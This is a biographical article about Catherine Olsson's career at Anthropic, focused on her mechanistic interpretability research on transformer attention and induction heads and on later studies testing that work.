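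Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. This shows how easily a mistake could go unread, though not that people have lost the ability to stop one.

Olsson also told Collins that accidents with such technology threaten everyone, so treating AI as a contest between nations is "not the way forward". She said global collaboration will be crucial. Ziegler had supported the same view in 2018, saying that if countries coordinate well, there is less of a race and researchers have more time to solve the technical problems.

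## Research at Anthropic and present role

Anthropic started in January 2021. Olsson had moved there from grantmaking by 22 December that year, when its interpretability team published a paper that lists her as an author. She doesn't seem to have explained the move in public, but she already knew some of the founders, having written papers with Tom Brown and Chris Olah at Google Brain.

Olsson was an early employee of Anthropic, though some online profiles wrongly call Olsson a co-founder. Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 names seven co-founders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Olah. It adds that Ben Mann is often called a co-founder too, as Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, also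 counts seven.

She joined Olah's work on interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network computes internally. Her closest colleagues there were Nelson Elhage, an engineer, and Neel Nanda, who later led similar research at Google DeepMind. They worked on mechanistic interpretability, a branch in which researchers try to reconstruct the steps of a network's calculation from its weights, much as a programmer might work out what a program does without its source code. The forum post *transformer circuits* quotes the question they started from: "Can we reverse engineer transformer language models into human-understandable computer programs?"

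### Transformers and attention heads

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The model uses the final vector at the last position to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

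Each layer usually has two parts. One, the MLP, processes the vector at each position separately. The other consists of attention heads, which are the only components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head calculates three shorter vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current position's query by the key of each earlier position, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a score. A high score means that the two match. Apart from a scaling factor, the weight on earlier position j is

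weight on j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all positions.

The head then multiplies each value by its weight and outputs the sum. If three positions score 4, 1 and 0, their weights are about 94%, 5% and 2%, so the head copies almost entirely from the first.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains almost completely how very small transformers do this. Olsson was one of its three core research contributors. The paper covers models with one or two layers and no MLPs, which makes the mathematics tractable. It shows that an attention head's calculation separates into two parts that can be studied independently. Where the head attends depends on queries and keys, and what it copies from there depends on values. In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can also use what a head in the first layer has written. The most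 interesting result of combining heads this way was the induction head.

### How an induction head works

If token B followed token A earlier in the text, and A has now come up again, an induction head makes B more likely. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and suppose each word is one token:

1. A head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, copies into each position some information about the token before it. The position of "sat" now holds the information that "cat" came just before.
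2. At the second "cat", the induction head's query represents "cat". Its keys represent the preceding token at each position, so the query matches the key at "sat".
3. The head attends to "sat" and copies it forward, which raises the probability that the model predicts "sat".

Once "sat" is in the text, the same steps make "on" more likely, and they repeat for the rest of the sentence. The rule works for any A and B, so the model can continue a sequence that never appeared in its training data.

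It also explains why a standard one-layer transformer has no induction heads. A single head calculates its score from the two positions it is comparing. Without an earlier head, the position of "sat" contains no information that "cat" came before it.

### In-context Learning and Induction Heads

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues went on to study whether these heads matter in models of realistic size. Their paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a language model's ability to predict text better by using what appeared earlier in it, without further training.

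According to the paper's statement of contributions, Olsson did most of the work, with Olah as her mentor. Olah had first noticed an odd bump in a two-layer model's training curve and connected it to in-context learning. Olsson then led the data collection and analysis, including many experiments left out of the final paper. Elhage built the software for looking inside the models and trained some of the small ones. The people the team thanks for detailed correspondence include Dan Hendrycks and Ethan Perez, two of the PhD students Olsson had chosen for Open Philanthropy's fellowship.

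Nobody could interpret the weights of a large model directly, so Olsson and colleagues drew partly on the methods of brain research. They compared themselves to a neuroscientist who watches a brain develop, studies patients with brain injuries and disturbs particular brain areas in animals.

They studied 34 models. Twelve were small, with one to six layers, half with MLPs and half without. Six formed a full-scale series ranging from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The other 16 were variants of the small models, with different training data or a change to the architecture. The researchers saved copies of each model during training, 200 for a small model and 14 or 15 for a full-scale one.

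The researchers measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model typically gives the right token a probability of 0.20 at the 50th position and 0.30 at the 500th, the loss falls from about 1.6 to 1.2. The score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, or about −0.4 in this example, and the researchers generally quote it without the minus sign.

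Olsson and her colleagues also needed a test for induction heads that would work in any model. They fed in a sequence of random tokens, repeated it, and checked whether each head attended to the token that had come next the first time and made the model more likely to predict it. They used random tokens so that the model couldn't rely on familiar phrases.

#### The six lines of evidence

The first line of evidence is timing. The in-context learning score stayed below 0.15 until the models had been trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, jumped to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then hardly changed. Induction heads and the bump in the training curve appeared in the same window. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the jump. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models got much better during this window at predicting the last piece of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse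 at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" until then. An induction head would produce both effects.

But two things that appear together may have a common cause, and all the models with the same training data saw it in the same order. The researchers therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. They mixed each position's key with the key of the position before it:

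new key at j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. If s is 0.3, the key at "sat" is 70% the key for "cat", so a later "cat" can match it without using another head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is much better evidence than timing alone, but it shows only that the mechanism is enough to produce the jump, and a large model may have other mechanisms that also produce it.

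The strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 tests in which the team removed one head at a time from trained models and measured the change in the in-context learning score. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the score. The researchers attribute this increase to worse ordinary prediction, which left more for context to improve, so the score depends partly on how good the model is at everything else.

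They then looked at what induction heads do in a 13-billion-parameter model. One head that passed the random-token test also matched words across English, French and German. Another processed invented lines such as "January bird", each followed by a number for its category. For "January bird", it attended mostly to "April fish", which has the same pattern of month and animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. It put about 65% of its attention on the right places, compared with about 25% if spread evenly over the four categories. These examples make it plausible that copying heads do more than copy, but the team selected them and they cover very few tasks. The translation head also scored only 0.20 on the copying test, against 0.89 for a head that repeats text literally. The researchers guess that later layers complete the task.

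A fifth argument draws on the mathematics of the earlier paper, which lets researchers read the mechanism from the weights of the smallest models and see that it must help with later tokens. The same mechanism could match similar meanings instead of identical tokens if the earlier layers supplied suitable vectors. Finally, the large models looked like the small ones on every measurement, so the same explanation may hold for both.

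#### How far the evidence reaches

Olsson and colleagues graded their own case by the best evidence for each claim:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

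The evidence is weaker for large models because the team didn't remove any heads from them. A large model has more heads to remove, and each test takes longer, so the computation needed grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.33. By that estimate, a full set of removals on the largest model would take about 10,000 times as much computation as on the smallest of the six. The team also tried the changed architecture only in models with one or two layers.

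Extrapolating from small models is risky because an induction head is one example of a head that builds on an earlier head's output, and a large model has room for many other kinds. Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative explanation was that these other kinds might form in the same window and together contribute more to in-context learning. They also thought their case was stronger for when the score jumped than for the end of training, because the mechanism could change while the score stayed the same.

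Outside researchers confirmed the basic finding. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, found the same pairs of heads in two-layer models and replaced their attention with simple written rules. For the first head, a rule that attended only to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. For the induction head, a rule that matched one earlier token recovered about 65%, and matching two in a row recovered another 10%. The simple description is therefore good but incomplete, even in a tiny model. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found heads that met the definition in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two publicly available models.

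The team's ultimate concern was safety. If an ability can appear abruptly during training, a dangerous one might too. In-context learning also means that a model's behaviour can change after training, depending on the text it is given. Some researchers had speculated that a model might learn in context by running a hidden optimisation process. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of that, and in small models they had found a much simpler mechanism. Olsson and Elhage discussed their work on transformers on The Gradient Podcast in August 2022.

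### Later tests

The most important later test is *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), by Yin and Steinhardt. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt demonstrates. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations, the output represents something like "give the French word". When they removed each kind of head from 12 language models, they found that the models' ability to learn a task from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models.

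This counts against the broad version of the 2022 hypothesis, but the two studies measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, across all kinds of text. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks. In the 2022 results, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same score, although large models are far better at picking up a task from examples. This was an early hint that the two measures differ. The large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which come before the tokens used to calculate the score. The 2022 team called the constant score strange and suggested that the same improvement is harder to achieve from a better starting point.

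Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads begin as induction heads and change during training. They speculate that learning to copy helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. If so, the 2022 paper correctly described how in-context learning starts, but its account of how large models eventually do it was wrong or at least incomplete.

In other experiments, induction heads still prove essential when a task depends on repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing all the induction heads from three models and giving the models artificial token sequences to continue. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The one with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little or no difference. The 2022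 team couldn't run this experiment at scale. Its result is clear, but the task suits induction heads because the next token in each sequence has to come from earlier ones.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) helps explain why the heads form when they do, showing that they emerge more slowly when the model trains on longer contexts. The window between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens is therefore probably specific to the 2022 models and their data, and other models may form the heads earlier or later.

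### Other papers and present role

Olsson also co-authored *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which deals with another obstacle to reading a network's weights. Researchers would like each number in a vector to stand for one feature of the input. The paper shows in tiny networks that a model can store more features in a vector than the vector has numbers, if few of them occur at the same time. For example, it can fit five features into two numbers by giving each a direction that points to a different corner of a pentagon. The features then interfere with each other a little, and each number reflects a mixture of them.

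Her name is also on several of Anthropic's early papers about training assistants. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021) tested simple ways to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), people compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and the assistant was trained to score well with that model. These papers have long author lists that include much of the company's technical staff at the time, so it is hard to tell from them what Olsson herself contributed.

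Her work later moved from interpretability to Claude. On her X profile, she has described the job as improving Claude's behaviour and building tools to support that. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, she posted tips from programming with it at the company. She advised people to save their code before letting Claude change it, because she often wanted to undo everything and explain the task differently. No public statement from 2026 seems to describe her role, so the latest dated evidence for this account is from February 2025.
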